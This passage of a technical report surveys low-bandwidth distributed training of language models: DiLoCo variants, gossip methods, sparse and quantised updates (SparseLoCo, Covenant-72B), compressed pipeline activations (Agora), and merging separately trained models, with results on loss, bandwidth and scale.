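Simulations suggest that larger models need hardly any more bandwidth with Streaming DiLoCo. For models of 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion parameters, it kept the chips busy 95% of the time with links of 1 to 5 Gbps, while ordinary data parallelism needed 100, 200 and 300 Gbps respectively. A larger model has more data to send, but each training step also takes longer, leaving more time to send it. This advantage depends on the number of chips. Epoch AI points out that developers generally train larger models on larger clusters, which shortens the time between exchanges.

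### Decoupled DiLoCo

Streaming DiLoCo still requires all replicas to keep in step. If one site loses power or its connection, the others soon have to stop and wait. A 2026 version, Decoupled DiLoCo, removes this requirement.

It divides the work between "learners", which each train one replica, and a central "syncer", which holds the shared weights and performs the outer step. The syncer does so little arithmetic that it can run on ordinary processors. After every step, each learner sends it a short progress report. When a fragment is due for synchronisation, the syncer waits only until a minimum number of learners, called a quorum, have reported. It collects the fragment from those learners, computes the update and sends it out. A learner that is offline has no influence on that round. When it returns after a long absence, it copies up-to-date weights from another learner and resumes training.

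Because learners may have done different amounts of work by then, the syncer does not count them equally. It gives each one a weight based on what the learner has done since it last received an update to that fragment:

weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

The first factor is the number of tokens that the learner has processed. The second is its average batch size, which matters because a gradient computed from more text is less noisy. Suppose learner A takes 24 steps of 1 million tokens each, while learner B has lost half its chips and takes 24 steps of half a million each. Counting tokens in millions, A's weight is 24 × 1 = 24 and B's is 12 × 0.5 = 6, so B has a quarter of A's influence even though it has processed half as much text.

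In most of its experiments, the Decoupled DiLoCo Team set the quorum to one, so the syncer needed only one learner to proceed. This setting alone harmed the model, because the syncer often merged the work of only one learner at a time. The team therefore added a grace window, in which the syncer waits for more learners after the quorum has reported, using any spare time before the update is due.

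In a test with eight learners on two generations of Google's chips, the syncer first waited for all eight. The chips did useful work 84% of the time, and the model averaged 37.6 on a set of vision tests. With a quorum of one, the chips were busy all the time, but the vision score fell to 25.7. Adding a grace window raised the score to 37.0 and still kept the chips busy all the time. Text scores changed in the same direction, but by less.

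The team also simulated hardware failures while training a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens. The simulation represented 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, so a chip failed about every 26 seconds. Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for an ordinary data-parallel system that could drop broken chips and add them back. The finished models had nearly the same average scores on text, 69.8 and 69.7. The real experiments ran on thousands of chips at most, but Google has also used the method for a training run across four regions.

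The method suits a company with several data centres better than a group of strangers. It still relies on a central syncer and an organisation to run it, so it is distributed rather than decentralised training.

### Gossip methods

Other researchers have removed the central exchange. In gossip methods, each replica communicates with only a few others at a time, and information spreads through the group over several rounds. Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon (2026), in *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining*, combine this with DiLoCo in a method called GASLoC. Each replica still takes H steps alone, then averages its result with that of one randomly chosen partner, or two in another version, and takes an outer step with momentum. The partners change every round. The replicas never hold identical weights after the start, so the final model is the average of all of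 them.

The main benefit of exchanging with only one or two partners is that a slow connection holds up fewer replicas. The effect on total traffic is smaller. The researchers estimate that an exchange with one partner takes half as long as a full exchange among all replicas, and that one with two partners takes about the same time. A poorly connected replica can also take fewer training steps per round, so that it is ready when its partners are. In one simulated test, seven machines had 1 Gbps connections and the eighth had 100 Mbps. With DiLoCo, every machine waited for the slow one in every round. With GASLoC, the slow machine took 15 steps instead of 30 when it exchanged with one partner, and training reached the same loss in much less time.

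GASLoC's model quality fell behind DiLoCo's as the number of replicas grew. For a model with 551 million parameters and H = 30, GASLoC with two partners matched DiLoCo's loss of 2.64 at 8 replicas. At 16 replicas, GASLoC's loss was 2.72 with two partners and 2.81 with one, compared with 2.67 for DiLoCo. This is expected, since a replica with two partners receives information from a smaller share of the group as the group grows.

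*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* describes splitting each synchronisation into two rounds of partial mixing. One runs while the chips keep training, and the other pauses them to bring the replicas into closer agreement. Developers can adjust this compromise between idle time and stability. In tests on models of up to about a billion parameters, the method kept chips much busier than DiLoCo did on slow links, with comparable or nearly identical training quality.

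Gossip comes closer than Decoupled DiLoCo to training that nobody controls, because no single machine has to collect all the replicas' updates. But it still needs some coordination. In GASLoC, for instance, the replicas have to agree on which of them exchange with each other in each round.

### How the loss changes with scale

Charles and colleagues made the most thorough measurements of the penalty for letting replicas drift apart. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using ordinary data parallelism and DiLoCo with 1, 2, 4 and 8 replicas. They searched for the best learning rate and batch size for every combination, to make the comparison fair. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and H was 30. They then fitted curves to the results and checked them by training models of 4 billion and 10 billion parameters with settings chosen from the curves.

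The table gives DiLoCo's loss relative to ordinary data parallelism for a selection of the models. A plus sign means that DiLoCo did worse.

| Parameters | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.2% | not tested |
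| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

The penalty grows with the number of replicas and shrinks as the model gets larger, at least up to 2.4 billion parameters. With eight replicas, DiLoCo did worse than ordinary training at every size. It had done better in the 2023 experiment, but the researchers had not then searched for the best settings for both methods in this way.

It is less clear whether the penalty keeps shrinking. With four replicas it fell from 2.0% to 0.3% and then stayed there. The fitted curves, extrapolated to larger models, predict that DiLoCo with four replicas should overtake ordinary training at around 4 billion parameters, but at 10 billion it was still slightly behind. The curves predicted the loss to within a few percent, which is good for a scaling law but too coarse to settle a difference of a fraction of a percent. The study also included no models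 above 2.4 billion parameters trained with eight replicas, the most informative case for training at many sites.

These small percentages matter because reducing the loss even a little takes a lot of computation. On the curve for ordinary training, making up for a loss that is 1.1% too high takes about 25% more computation. Epoch AI used the same study to estimate that eight DiLoCo replicas need about 1.5 times as much computation as one to reach the same result. A developer could supply the extra computation in either case.

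The effect of H is milder. Charles and colleagues varied it from 1 to 300. Synchronising after every step gave the worst results, apparently because the outer step is not suited to such short intervals. Beyond that, the loss rose as H increased, but less steeply for larger models. The researchers also trained some models on up to 16 times as many tokens, since companies often train well past 20 tokens per parameter. With up to four replicas, DiLoCo performed about as well relative to ordinary training as it had before.

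Adding replicas is a bigger problem than lengthening the interval between synchronisations. Cagnasso and colleagues ran DiLoCo with up to 32 replicas as a baseline for their own method, using the same amount of text each time. For a model with 134 million parameters, ordinary training reached a loss of 3.18. DiLoCo reached 3.30 with 8 replicas, 3.40 with 16 and 3.53 with 32, which is 11% worse. The penalty is probably smaller for larger models. With 551 million parameters, the loss was 2.64 with ordinary training and 2.67 with 16 DiLoCo replicas. Still, the trend makes a few large sites a better choice than many small ones, and they are also the easiest for a monitor to find.

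### Does the damage appear later?

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, but learning to predict text is only the first stage of making a useful assistant. Developers then fine-tune the model on conversations and tasks. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) found in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* that a model trained with DiLoCo could look acceptable after the first stage and fail in the later ones.

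They used nanochat, a small open-source program by Andrej Karpathy that covers every stage of building a chatbot, to train a model of about 550 million parameters on eight workers. H was 100 in the first stage and 30 afterwards. After the first stage, the DiLoCo model scored 0.179 on a general benchmark and the ordinary model scored 0.207. After fine-tuning, the ordinary model answered 33% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. The DiLoCo model got 25%, the score expected from guessing. Switching the DiLoCo model to ordinary training after the first stage did not improve its results. The researchers concluded that training apart had damaged the model's internal representations in a way that later training could not repair.

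The Decoupled DiLoCo Team tested this directly and disagreed. It used the same recipe to fine-tune three 5-billion-parameter models, each already trained on 1 trillion tokens, one with ordinary data parallelism and two with Decoupled DiLoCo. The scores are percentages.

| First-stage training | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Several languages (GMMLU) | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Code (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
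| Ordinary data parallelism | 21.4 | 42.3 | 23.8 | 22.0 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 18.6 | 43.3 | 35.4 | 22.6 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo with simulated failures | 18.3 | 42.4 | 28.7 | 22.0 |

The team's explanation is that the nanochat model was already worse before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning does not close such a gap. Acker and colleagues report a loss gap of about 0.15 to 0.20 after the first stage, which supports this explanation, and they consider the gap consistent with earlier work. But Charles and colleagues measured a gap of only 0.045 for a model of the same size with eight replicas, using a shorter interval and carefully tuned settings. A gap three or four times as large suggests that something about the nanochat set-up, perhaps the untuned settings, made DiLoCo perform unusually badly.

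The newer result is also more relevant to large-scale training, since the model was nine times as large and the method more mature. The method may still reduce performance, though. Both Decoupled DiLoCo models scored about 3 points lower on the knowledge test, and the mathematics scores vary so much among the three models that small differences on other tests could easily be noise.

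## Sending smaller messages

With DiLoCo, replicas exchange messages rarely, but each message is as long as before, so the 671-billion-parameter model would still need 11 years of transfers at 60 Mbps. To shorten the messages, developers can use fewer bits for each number (quantisation), send only some of the numbers (sparsification), or both. Both methods make the updates that other replicas receive inaccurate, and most of the research is about keeping this from harming the model.

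### Fewer bits and fewer numbers

Training software normally stores each number in a gradient in 32 or 16 bits. Quantisation rounds each number to one of a few allowed values, so that a short code can stand for it. If there are four allowed values, the code needs only two bits. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) divides the range of the numbers into four equal intervals and averages the numbers in each. The message contains a 2-bit code for each number and a table of the four averages, which the receiver uses to turn the codes back into numbers.

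With sparsification, a replica usually sends only the entries furthest from zero, a rule known as top-k. When Sarfi and colleagues sent about 3% of the entries for a 512-million-parameter model, the final loss was 2.70 with top-k and 2.98 with a random selection, compared with 2.69 for ordinary data parallelism. The message also has to include the position of each number so that the receiver can match it to the right weight.

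### Storing the unsent remainder

Discarding small entries does lasting damage if it affects the same weights every time. Suppose training lowers one weight by 0.01 per round on every replica, but the messages only have room for changes larger than 0.05. No replica ever sends the change, so the shared weight never moves.

Error feedback solves this problem. Each replica keeps a running total of what it has not sent and adds that total to its next pseudo-gradient before choosing what to send. In the example, if the old total shrinks by 5% each round, the total passes 0.05 in the sixth round. The replica then sends a change of about 0.053 and resets the total to zero. The shared weight receives most of the 0.06 it was due, up to five rounds late.

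The stored total also filters out noise. If a weight's changes alternate between up and down, they largely cancel in the total and are seldom sent. Changes that persist in one direction add up until they are large enough to send. A replica can store its rounding errors in the same way, so error feedback also makes coarse quantisation safer.

### SparseLoCo

SparseLoCo, by Sarfi and colleagues, combines rare exchanges, sparsification, quantisation and error feedback. Each replica r keeps a running total, eᵣ, with one entry per weight. A round works as follows.

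1. The replica starts from the shared weights θ, takes H training steps with AdamW, ends with weights θᵣ and computes its pseudo-gradient, as in DiLoCo: Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ
2. It adds the pseudo-gradient to the slightly faded total: eᵣ = 0.95 × old eᵣ + Δᵣ
3. It divides the weights into chunks of 4,096, picks the k largest entries of eᵣ in each chunk, and quantises them to make its message: mᵣ = Q(Top-k(eᵣ))
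4. It subtracts the message from the total, which leaves the unsent entries and the rounding errors: new eᵣ = eᵣ − mᵣ
5. The R replicas exchange messages and average them: m = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_R) ÷ R
6. Every replica takes the same outer step, where α is the outer learning rate: new θ = θ − α × m

The outer step has no momentum, although momentum made DiLoCo work. Sarfi and colleagues first tried sparsifying DiLoCo's messages while keeping its momentum, and the model got much worse as the messages got sparser, with or without error feedback. They suspect that momentum keeps repeating the few large changes that are sent, so those changes dominate later updates.

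Error feedback can replace momentum because it is also a fading sum of past changes. In a test of this resemblance, each replica kept its own momentum and deleted the largest quarter of its entries after every exchange, while still sending complete pseudo-gradients. The loss was 2.761, against 2.760 for DiLoCo and 2.868 for DiLoCo without any momentum. Deleting the largest entries, as SparseLoCo does with its error-feedback total, therefore barely affected the loss.

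Nous Research, a company that trains models over the internet, developed another method called DeMo. In *DeMo* (2024), each replica adds its gradients to a local momentum, sends a compressed version of the largest components and subtracts what it sent, so the remainder stays in the momentum as error feedback. Replicas exchange these small messages after every training step, so they don't train separately for long periods, but the method remains sensitive to network delay.

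Sarfi and colleagues compared the methods on a 512-million-parameter model with 8 replicas and 10 billion tokens. DiLoCo and SparseLoCo synchronised every 15 steps. The totals below are message size multiplied by the number of exchanges.

| Method | Share of entries sent | Message size | Exchanges | Total sent per replica | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 100% | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2,494 GB | 2.69 |
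| DiLoCo, 8-bit | 100% | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo | 0.78% | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

When each replica sent only 3.12% of its changes, SparseLoCo nearly matched ordinary training with about 900 times less traffic. It also beat DiLoCo, so sending sparse messages seems to have improved training as well as saving bandwidth. This may be because replicas interfere with each other less when each sends only its most important changes.

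The advantage narrows when the replicas train apart for longer. The next table uses the same model, but the last row uses twice as much data, so results in that row can be compared fairly only with each other.

| H | DiLoCo | SparseLoCo sending 1.56% | SparseLoCo at its best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.76 | 2.74 | 2.70 (sending 3.12%) |
| 50 | 2.81 | 2.89 | 2.78 (sending 12.5% or 25%) |
| 100 | 2.87 | 3.02 | 2.82 (sending 25%) |
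| 250 | 2.77 | 3.00 | 2.73 (sending 50%) |

A longer round meaningfully changes more of the weights, so a very sparse message leaves out more of the important changes. Developers therefore cannot simply multiply the savings from a long interval by the savings from a sparse message. The pattern was weaker in a 178-million-parameter model, where SparseLoCo sending 1.56% tied with DiLoCo at H = 100.

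SparseLoCo also does not remove the penalty for using many replicas. With 32 replicas and H = 50, its best loss for the 512-million-parameter model was 2.88, which is lower than DiLoCo's 2.93 but about 7% higher than the loss from ordinary training. The largest controlled comparison used a 2-billion-parameter model and 16 replicas at the same interval, with SparseLoCo sending 6.25% of the entries. The losses were much closer, at 2.34 for ordinary training, 2.36 for SparseLoCo and 2.37 for DiLoCo.

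### How Covenant-72B made its messages 146 times smaller

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used SparseLoCo to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet with H = 30. Each participant sent 64 values from every chunk of 4,096, or 1.56%. Each value took 2 bits, and its position in the chunk took 12, enough to distinguish 4,096 positions.

- Uncompressed chunk: 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits
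- Compressed chunk: 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits
- Compression: 131,072 ÷ 896 ≈ 146

A complete message for the model shrinks from 288 gigabytes to about 2, and positions take up six-sevenths of the smaller message. An ideal encoding would need only about 7.4 bits per position, which would raise the compression ratio to about 219, but Lidin and colleagues found that encodings close to this limit took too much processing.

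The factor of 146 applies to what each participant uploads. Downloads shrink less, because merging sparse messages may save little data. An average of 20 complete pseudo-gradients is no longer than one of them, but an average of 20 sparse messages that each cover different positions can be nearly 20 times as long as one message. Covenant-72B's participants downloaded the individual messages of all the replicas selected for a round, up to 20, rather than an average. Nineteen messages from other replicas total about an eighth of the size of one uncompressed update.

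Gossip methods avoid this growth because each replica receives data from only a few partners. But gossip replicas hold different weights, so a change calculated from one replica's weights may not suit another's. *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026) solves this by sending the new values of the selected weights, corrected for the stored remainder, instead of the changes. Any partner can use these values, even if the two replicas have never exchanged data before.

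Smaller messages also let a replica reach more partners. For the same number of transmitted values, it can send 6.25% of its weights to two partners or 3.125% to four. In tests with 32 replicas of a 134-million-parameter model, SPICE reached a lower loss than the other gossip methods tested, including GASLoC, while sending less data. Nobody has yet reported a SPICE run at the scale of Covenant-72B.

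### How few bits are enough?

A Covenant-72B message averages about 0.22 bits per weight across all of the model's weights, compared with 4 for Streaming DiLoCo and 16 or 32 for ordinary training. A sparse message can average less than one bit per weight because it omits most weights.

The minimum message size is less clear when every weight gets a number. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) treats this as an optical engineering problem. A link budget compares the signal quality a fibre connection provides with the quality its users need. Reddy simulated four sites that send pseudo-gradients to a hub over long-distance fibre and receive the combined update back, with quantisation in both directions.

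The main test used a network of only 22,000 parameters, which Reddy trained to convergence from eight random starts. Sending 5 bits per value raised the final loss by about 0.4%, 4 bits by 1.8% and 3 bits by 5.2%. Reddy treated 5 bits as the requirement for this task. Using 5 bits instead of 16 would let one wavelength of light carry three times as many updates over 1,000 km of fibre.

Small rounding errors became serious in longer runs. After 640 rounds, 4-bit messages had raised the loss by 86%, because the hub updated its copy of the model without rounding while the sites applied rounded updates, and the copies drifted apart. The increase disappeared when the hub applied the same rounded updates as the sites.

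Reddy then trained a 70-million-parameter language model from scratch. Sending one bit per value did no measurable harm during the first 340 rounds. But Reddy ran this test only once, the model was still far from fully trained, and the same 1-bit code failed on the small network when training ran to convergence. Reddy concludes only that the requirement is between 1 and 5 bits, and says the missing measurement is the accuracy a language model needs late in training. All of these results come from simulation, and Reddy did not fit the assumptions about the link's error correction and signal drift to a real system.

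Sarfi and colleagues offer some evidence about complete training. Encoding the values that SparseLoCo selected with 2 bits each gave the same loss as using 32, but using 1 bit raised the loss from 2.70 to 4.79, and the run failed. Their method used a different encoding and had error feedback, so the result does not settle Reddy's question, but it suggests that 1-bit success early in training does not reliably predict how good the finished model will be.

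### When the model does not fit at one site

All the methods so far assume that each site can hold a complete copy of the model. A model with 671 billion weights takes up 1.3 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, and AdamW stores two more numbers for every weight. A site without enough memory for all of this can hold only part of the model.

Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layers. The first machine runs its layers on a piece of text and passes the results, called activations, to the machine with the next layers. The last machine computes the error. Gradients for the activations then travel back along the same route, and each machine uses them to compute the gradients for its own weights. The weights and their gradients stay on their own machines, but activations have to cross every boundary for every piece of text, so a developer cannot save traffic by waiting H steps between exchanges.

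Traffic depends on the model's width, d, which is how many numbers represent each token between layers. A boundary carries d numbers per token in each direction. The computation inside a layer is mostly multiplication by matrices whose size grows with d². If the width doubles, the traffic doubles but the computation roughly quadruples. The machines then do roughly twice as much work for each number they send, so a slow link holds them up less.

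*SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) describes a training method built around this advantage for unreliable, poorly connected machines. SWARM assembles temporary pipelines at random and rebalances them when a machine fails. The researchers used it with compression to train a language model with 1 billion parameters on cheap cloud chips that the provider could withdraw at any time, over connections slower than 200 Mbps. The model would have had about 13 billion parameters if several layers had not shared the same weights.

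The argument assumes that chip speed and the number of pipeline stages stay the same. Faster chips finish each piece sooner and leave less time for the transfer. A larger model may also need more stages to fit in memory, and every extra stage adds a delay.

### Compressed activations

Error feedback helps little with activations. A replica can correct a weight in a later round, but an activation belongs to one piece of text and the next layers use it immediately. Any compression error therefore passes through the rest of the model and grows as compression at later boundaries adds more.

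Pluralis Research, another company that trains models over the internet, avoids the error by changing the model. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer adds its output to a running total that passes from layer to layer. Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Subspace Networks*, restrict what the layers may add to combinations of k fixed directions, where k is much smaller than d. The sender can then describe the total for each token with k numbers:

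sent = (X − known part) × U

Here X is the table of activations, with one row of d numbers for each token. U is a fixed table of k directions, and every machine has a copy. The known part comes from the tokens and their positions, which the receiver already has. The receiver multiplies the message by U's transpose and adds the known part to recover X exactly, so any drop in the model's performance comes from the restriction on what it can learn.

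Ramasinghe and colleagues report compressing messages by up to 99% without slowing learning. Models with about a billion parameters, trained over 80 Mbps connections, matched the convergence of a centralised system with 100 Gbps links.

Long inputs create a separate problem, because when several machines each process part of a document, they have to exchange data at every layer. In *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training*, Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2025) compressed this traffic by more than 95%. They trained models of up to about a billion parameters on inputs of more than 100,000 tokens over 300 Mbps links.

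### Agora

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, July 2026) describes the system that Pluralis used to apply these ideas in a public run. The model, Pluralis-8B, has 8.6 billion parameters and a width of 5,120. The system divided it into seven stages and gave copies of each stage to several machines. Separate programs called trainers sent each piece of text through one machine per stage, favouring faster machines and skipping any that had failed.

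The activations for 4,096 tokens take up 84 megabytes at 32 bits per number, and would take more than 3 seconds to send over a 200 Mbps link. Agora sent about 51 numbers per token instead of 5,120. The transfer took about a hundredth as long and could overlap with computation.

Copies of the same stage also had to stay similar. Agora's machines kept them similar by averaging weights, and never exchanged weight gradients. Every 20 steps they averaged a different 5% of their weights, so each weight was averaged once every 400 steps. Weights change slowly, so an average that is a few steps old is still useful, and the machines could keep training while it arrived. Each machine then added the difference between the average and the values it had sent to its current weights, which preserved the training it had done in the meantime.

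The run lasted 40 days and covered 500 billion tokens. The 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, joined and left throughout, and each needed a connection of at least 200 Mbps. For the same computing power, Agora processed 63% as many tokens as a centralised system of H100s, so a developer would need about 1.6 times as much computing capacity to finish in the same time. The model's loss stayed close to that of a centralised reference run.

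Agora still depended heavily on its operator, Pluralis. Contributors could host only the middle stages. Pluralis ran the first and last stages on cloud machines with fast connections, kept four of its own machines in each middle stage, and used only its own machines to compute the averages. At one point during the run, Pluralis's live dashboard showed the company supplying 92% of the computing power. The run shows that consumer machines can contribute to training a model of this size, but not that they could have trained it alone.

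Avraham and colleagues expect larger models to suit the system better, for the same reason as in SWARM. The number of directions needed also grew more slowly than the width, from about 40 for a 1-billion-parameter model with a width of 2,048 to 51 for Pluralis-8B. They acknowledge that two models are too few to establish a trend. A later run, Pluralis-13B, was a systems test on only 62.4 billion tokens, according to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*. In that run, machines could pass activations directly to each other.

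Developers could also split a model into stages and still exchange sparse updates among the copies of each stage. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) describes a version of SparseLoCo that does this and keeps a separate error-feedback total for each stage.

### The 671-billion-parameter model again

If Covenant-72B's compression worked equally well on the 671-billion-parameter model, one exchange at 60 Mbps would take about 82 minutes instead of 8 days.

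| Method | Exchanges | Time per exchange | Total transfer time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 235,000 | 8 days | 5,000 years |
| H = 500, uncompressed | 470 | 8 days | 11 years |
| H = 30, 146 times smaller | 7,833 | 82 minutes | 15 months |
| H = 500, 146 times smaller | 470 | 82 minutes | 4 weeks |

DeepSeek's run took 54 days, so at H = 500 the transfers would no longer be the longest part of the job. If the chips stopped during each exchange, they would work about two-thirds of the time at H = 500 but only 11% of the time at H = 30. Keeping them busy 95% of the time at H = 30 would require a link of about 9 Gbps. That is slower than every speed in the cluster definitions discussed earlier, so link speed alone would be a poor test of whether sites can train together.

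These figures depend on several assumptions.

- **One upload and one download per round.** If 20 replicas exchanged messages as in Covenant-72B, each would download 19. At 60 Mbps in both directions, the transfers would take ten times as long, or about 9 months at H = 500. Faster downloads would reduce this.
- **A full replica at every site.** Each site would need a cluster with fast internal links.
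- **No loss of quality.** The run is assumed to need the same 235,000 steps as ordinary training, however many replicas take part.

The last assumption is doubtful for the 4-week figure, because nobody has tested messages this sparse at H = 500. At H = 250, Sarfi and colleagues got a loss of 3.00 when sending 1.56% of the entries, against 2.77 for DiLoCo, and their best results came from sending a quarter or half of them. If the large model needed to send a quarter of its entries at H = 500, the messages would be only about 21 times smaller than uncompressed ones, even with a more compact way of marking positions, and the transfers would take about 6 months. The 15-month figure has better support, because Covenant-72B used the same interval and compression on a model about a ninth of the size.

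Other combinations have worked only in small models. Sarfi and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model that synchronised every 15 steps. Sending SparseLoCo's messages in fragments, as in Streaming DiLoCo, cut peak traffic to a third with no change in loss. They also tried SparseLoCo on a 645-million-parameter model with specialised experts, the design that DeepSeek-V3 uses. SparseLoCo nearly matched ordinary training while sending 3.12% of the entries, but DeepSeek-V3 has about a thousand times as many parameters. Epoch AI expects some combinations to fail at larger scale, but thinks there are enough untried options that bandwidth is unlikely to limit internet training soon.

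## Merged runs and reinforcement learning: work done almost without contact

If a developer keeps lengthening the synchronisation interval, the run eventually has only one exchange. Each site trains its own copy of the model, and the developer merges the copies at the end. For the 671-billion-parameter model, each site would upload 1.3 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, which takes about two days at 60 Mbps. Bandwidth would hardly matter, and the harder problem would be making the merged model good enough to justify the computation used to train the copies.

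Reinforcement learning, which developers use after the main training phase, also needs little contact between sites, but for a different reason. Most of the work is running the model, and only a small part is changing it.

### Averaging finished models

Averaging the weights of two networks that started from different random weights usually produces a useless network. A network's internal units have no fixed order, so two networks can do the same job with their units in different places. For example, suppose two networks have two units each. Each unit multiplies the input x by its first weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and then multiplies by its second weight. The network's output is the sum of its two units' results.

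| | Weights of unit 1 | Weights of unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 and 1 | −1 and −1 | x |
| Network B | −1 and −1 | 1 and 1 | x |
| Average of A and B | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | always 0 |

Both networks return x for every input, but their average returns nothing at all.

Copies of one partly trained network don't have this problem, because their units already have settled roles. Researchers check whether two models are compatible by moving in a straight line from one set of weights to the other:

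θ(t) = (1 − t) × θ_A + t × θ_B, for t from 0 to 1

If the error stays low along the whole line between the two models, they have linear mode connectivity, and their average (t = 0.5) also works. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) copied image classifiers at various points in training and trained the copies on differently ordered data. Copies made after an early stage of training stayed connected.

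Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues used this in *Model soups* (2022). They fine-tuned one pre-trained model many times with different settings and averaged the results. The averaged model was often more accurate than the best single version and took no more compute to run.

A shared starting point makes the copies compatible, but averaging them still loses some of their progress. DiLoCo recovers some of this loss through momentum over many rounds, but a single merge has no later rounds. Merging also did not consistently reduce forgetting in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025), which counted the questions that models answered correctly before a later training stage and got wrong afterwards.

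### Specialists trained apart

A developer can also train specialists and keep them separate inside a larger system, instead of averaging copies that all learned the same kind of thing. In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) copied an existing language model, trained each copy on one domain, such as legal text or computer code, and added it to a collection. The specialists exchanged nothing during training. Given a new text, the collection estimates which domains the text resembles and weights the specialists' predictions accordingly. A collection of 64 specialists, with 22.4 billion parameters in total, predicted text as well as a conventional model trained with 2.5 times as much computation.

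*Branch-Train-MiX* (Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues, 2024) merges the specialists into one model. The researchers trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model separately on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. They kept the copies' feed-forward layers, which process each token independently, as separate experts in the merged model and averaged most of the other weights. They then trained the merged model as a whole so that it learned which expert to use for each token. This final stage needs the heavy communication of ordinary training, but only for a small part of the run.

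Google DeepMind's *DiPaCo* (2024) builds many "paths" out of shared blocks of layers, assigns each document to one path, and synchronises the shared blocks at long intervals, as DiLoCo does. With 256 possible paths of 150 million parameters each, the system outperformed an ordinary 1-billion-parameter model after the same number of training steps. But many paths trained in parallel during those steps, so the comparison does not control for total computation.

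*FlexOlmo* (2025), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, is meant for organisations that want to contribute to a model without handing over their data. Each data owner trains an expert on its own machines. Ai2's researchers then combine the experts, without joint training, using a router that takes account of each dataset's domain. Anyone running the finished model can remove the influence of an owner's data by leaving out that owner's expert. In tests with public data and seven specialised datasets, adding the separately trained experts improved on the general public-data expert by 41% on average. The combined model also beat earlier merging methods by 10.1% and did better than a standard mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data with the same number of FLOP.

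### Sites that hold only some of the experts

These methods train whole specialists separately. *FoMoE* (Sani, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a single mixture-of-experts model, the design that DeepSeek-V3 uses, by giving each site only some of the experts. All sites train the parts that every token uses, such as the attention layers, and synchronise them every K steps. Sites synchronise an expert only with other sites that hold a copy of it. If a token is routed to an expert that its site doesn't have, it can skip that expert.

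With M sites and O copies of each expert, the traffic per site in one synchronisation is:

traffic = shared part × 2(M − 1) ÷ M + all experts × 2(O − 1) ÷ M

Suppose eight sites train a model in which experts make up 60% of the weights. If every site holds the whole model, each one sends 1.75 times the size of the model per synchronisation. This drops to 1.15 times with four copies of each expert, and to 0.7 with one copy, because no expert then leaves its site. Holding fewer experts also reduces the memory each site needs, so the smallest site no longer limits the size of the model.

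The measured savings are modest. Sani and colleagues found that splitting up the experts cut traffic by a factor of at most 1.42 compared with methods that already synchronise rarely. They report up to 45 times less traffic than ordinary data parallelism, but most of that reduction comes from synchronising rarely. Keeping fewer copies of each expert made the model's predictions worse after the same number of training tokens, and about four copies gave the best compromise. Skipping tokens made training up to 1.4 times faster.

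The saving should grow with scale, because the experts' share of the weights rises from about 20% in the researchers' 150-million-parameter design to more than 60% in their 26-billion-parameter design. But their figures for 100 billion parameters are projections. The models they trained to measure quality had about 54 million parameters, and all the simulated sites had identical hardware and steady connections.

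### N small runs and one large run

If N merged runs were as good as one run N times larger, a group of small sites could match a large data centre without fast links between them. Some of these results seem to support that. FlexOlmo beat a joint run that used the same amount of computation, and Branch-Train-Merge matched a joint run that used 2.5 times as much.

But both methods gave each specialist its own subject, and this turns out to be essential. When Li and colleagues trained specialists on random portions of the data instead, the resulting collections performed poorly, although each specialist had done just as much training. This suggests that extra computation alone did not produce the gains.

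FlexOlmo's 41% improvement has a similar explanation. The figure compares a system trained on seven additional datasets with an expert that was not trained on them, so much of the gain probably reflects new information. Adding an expert trained on a hospital's medical records makes the model better at medicine, but has no obvious effect on how well it plans a long task or writes a proof. The comparison with a joint run that used equal computation is more relevant here, and it shows that separate training can be an efficient way to add specialist knowledge.

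A larger joint run improves a model differently from merging separately trained copies. Under the usual scaling rule, a developer with 64 times as much computation trains a model about eight times as large on about eight times as many tokens, and every part of the model can learn from all of the data. Merging 64 copies leaves the developer with 64 small models, or with one small model if their weights are averaged. Each copy has trained on only a small share of the data, and none can learn what requires a larger model.

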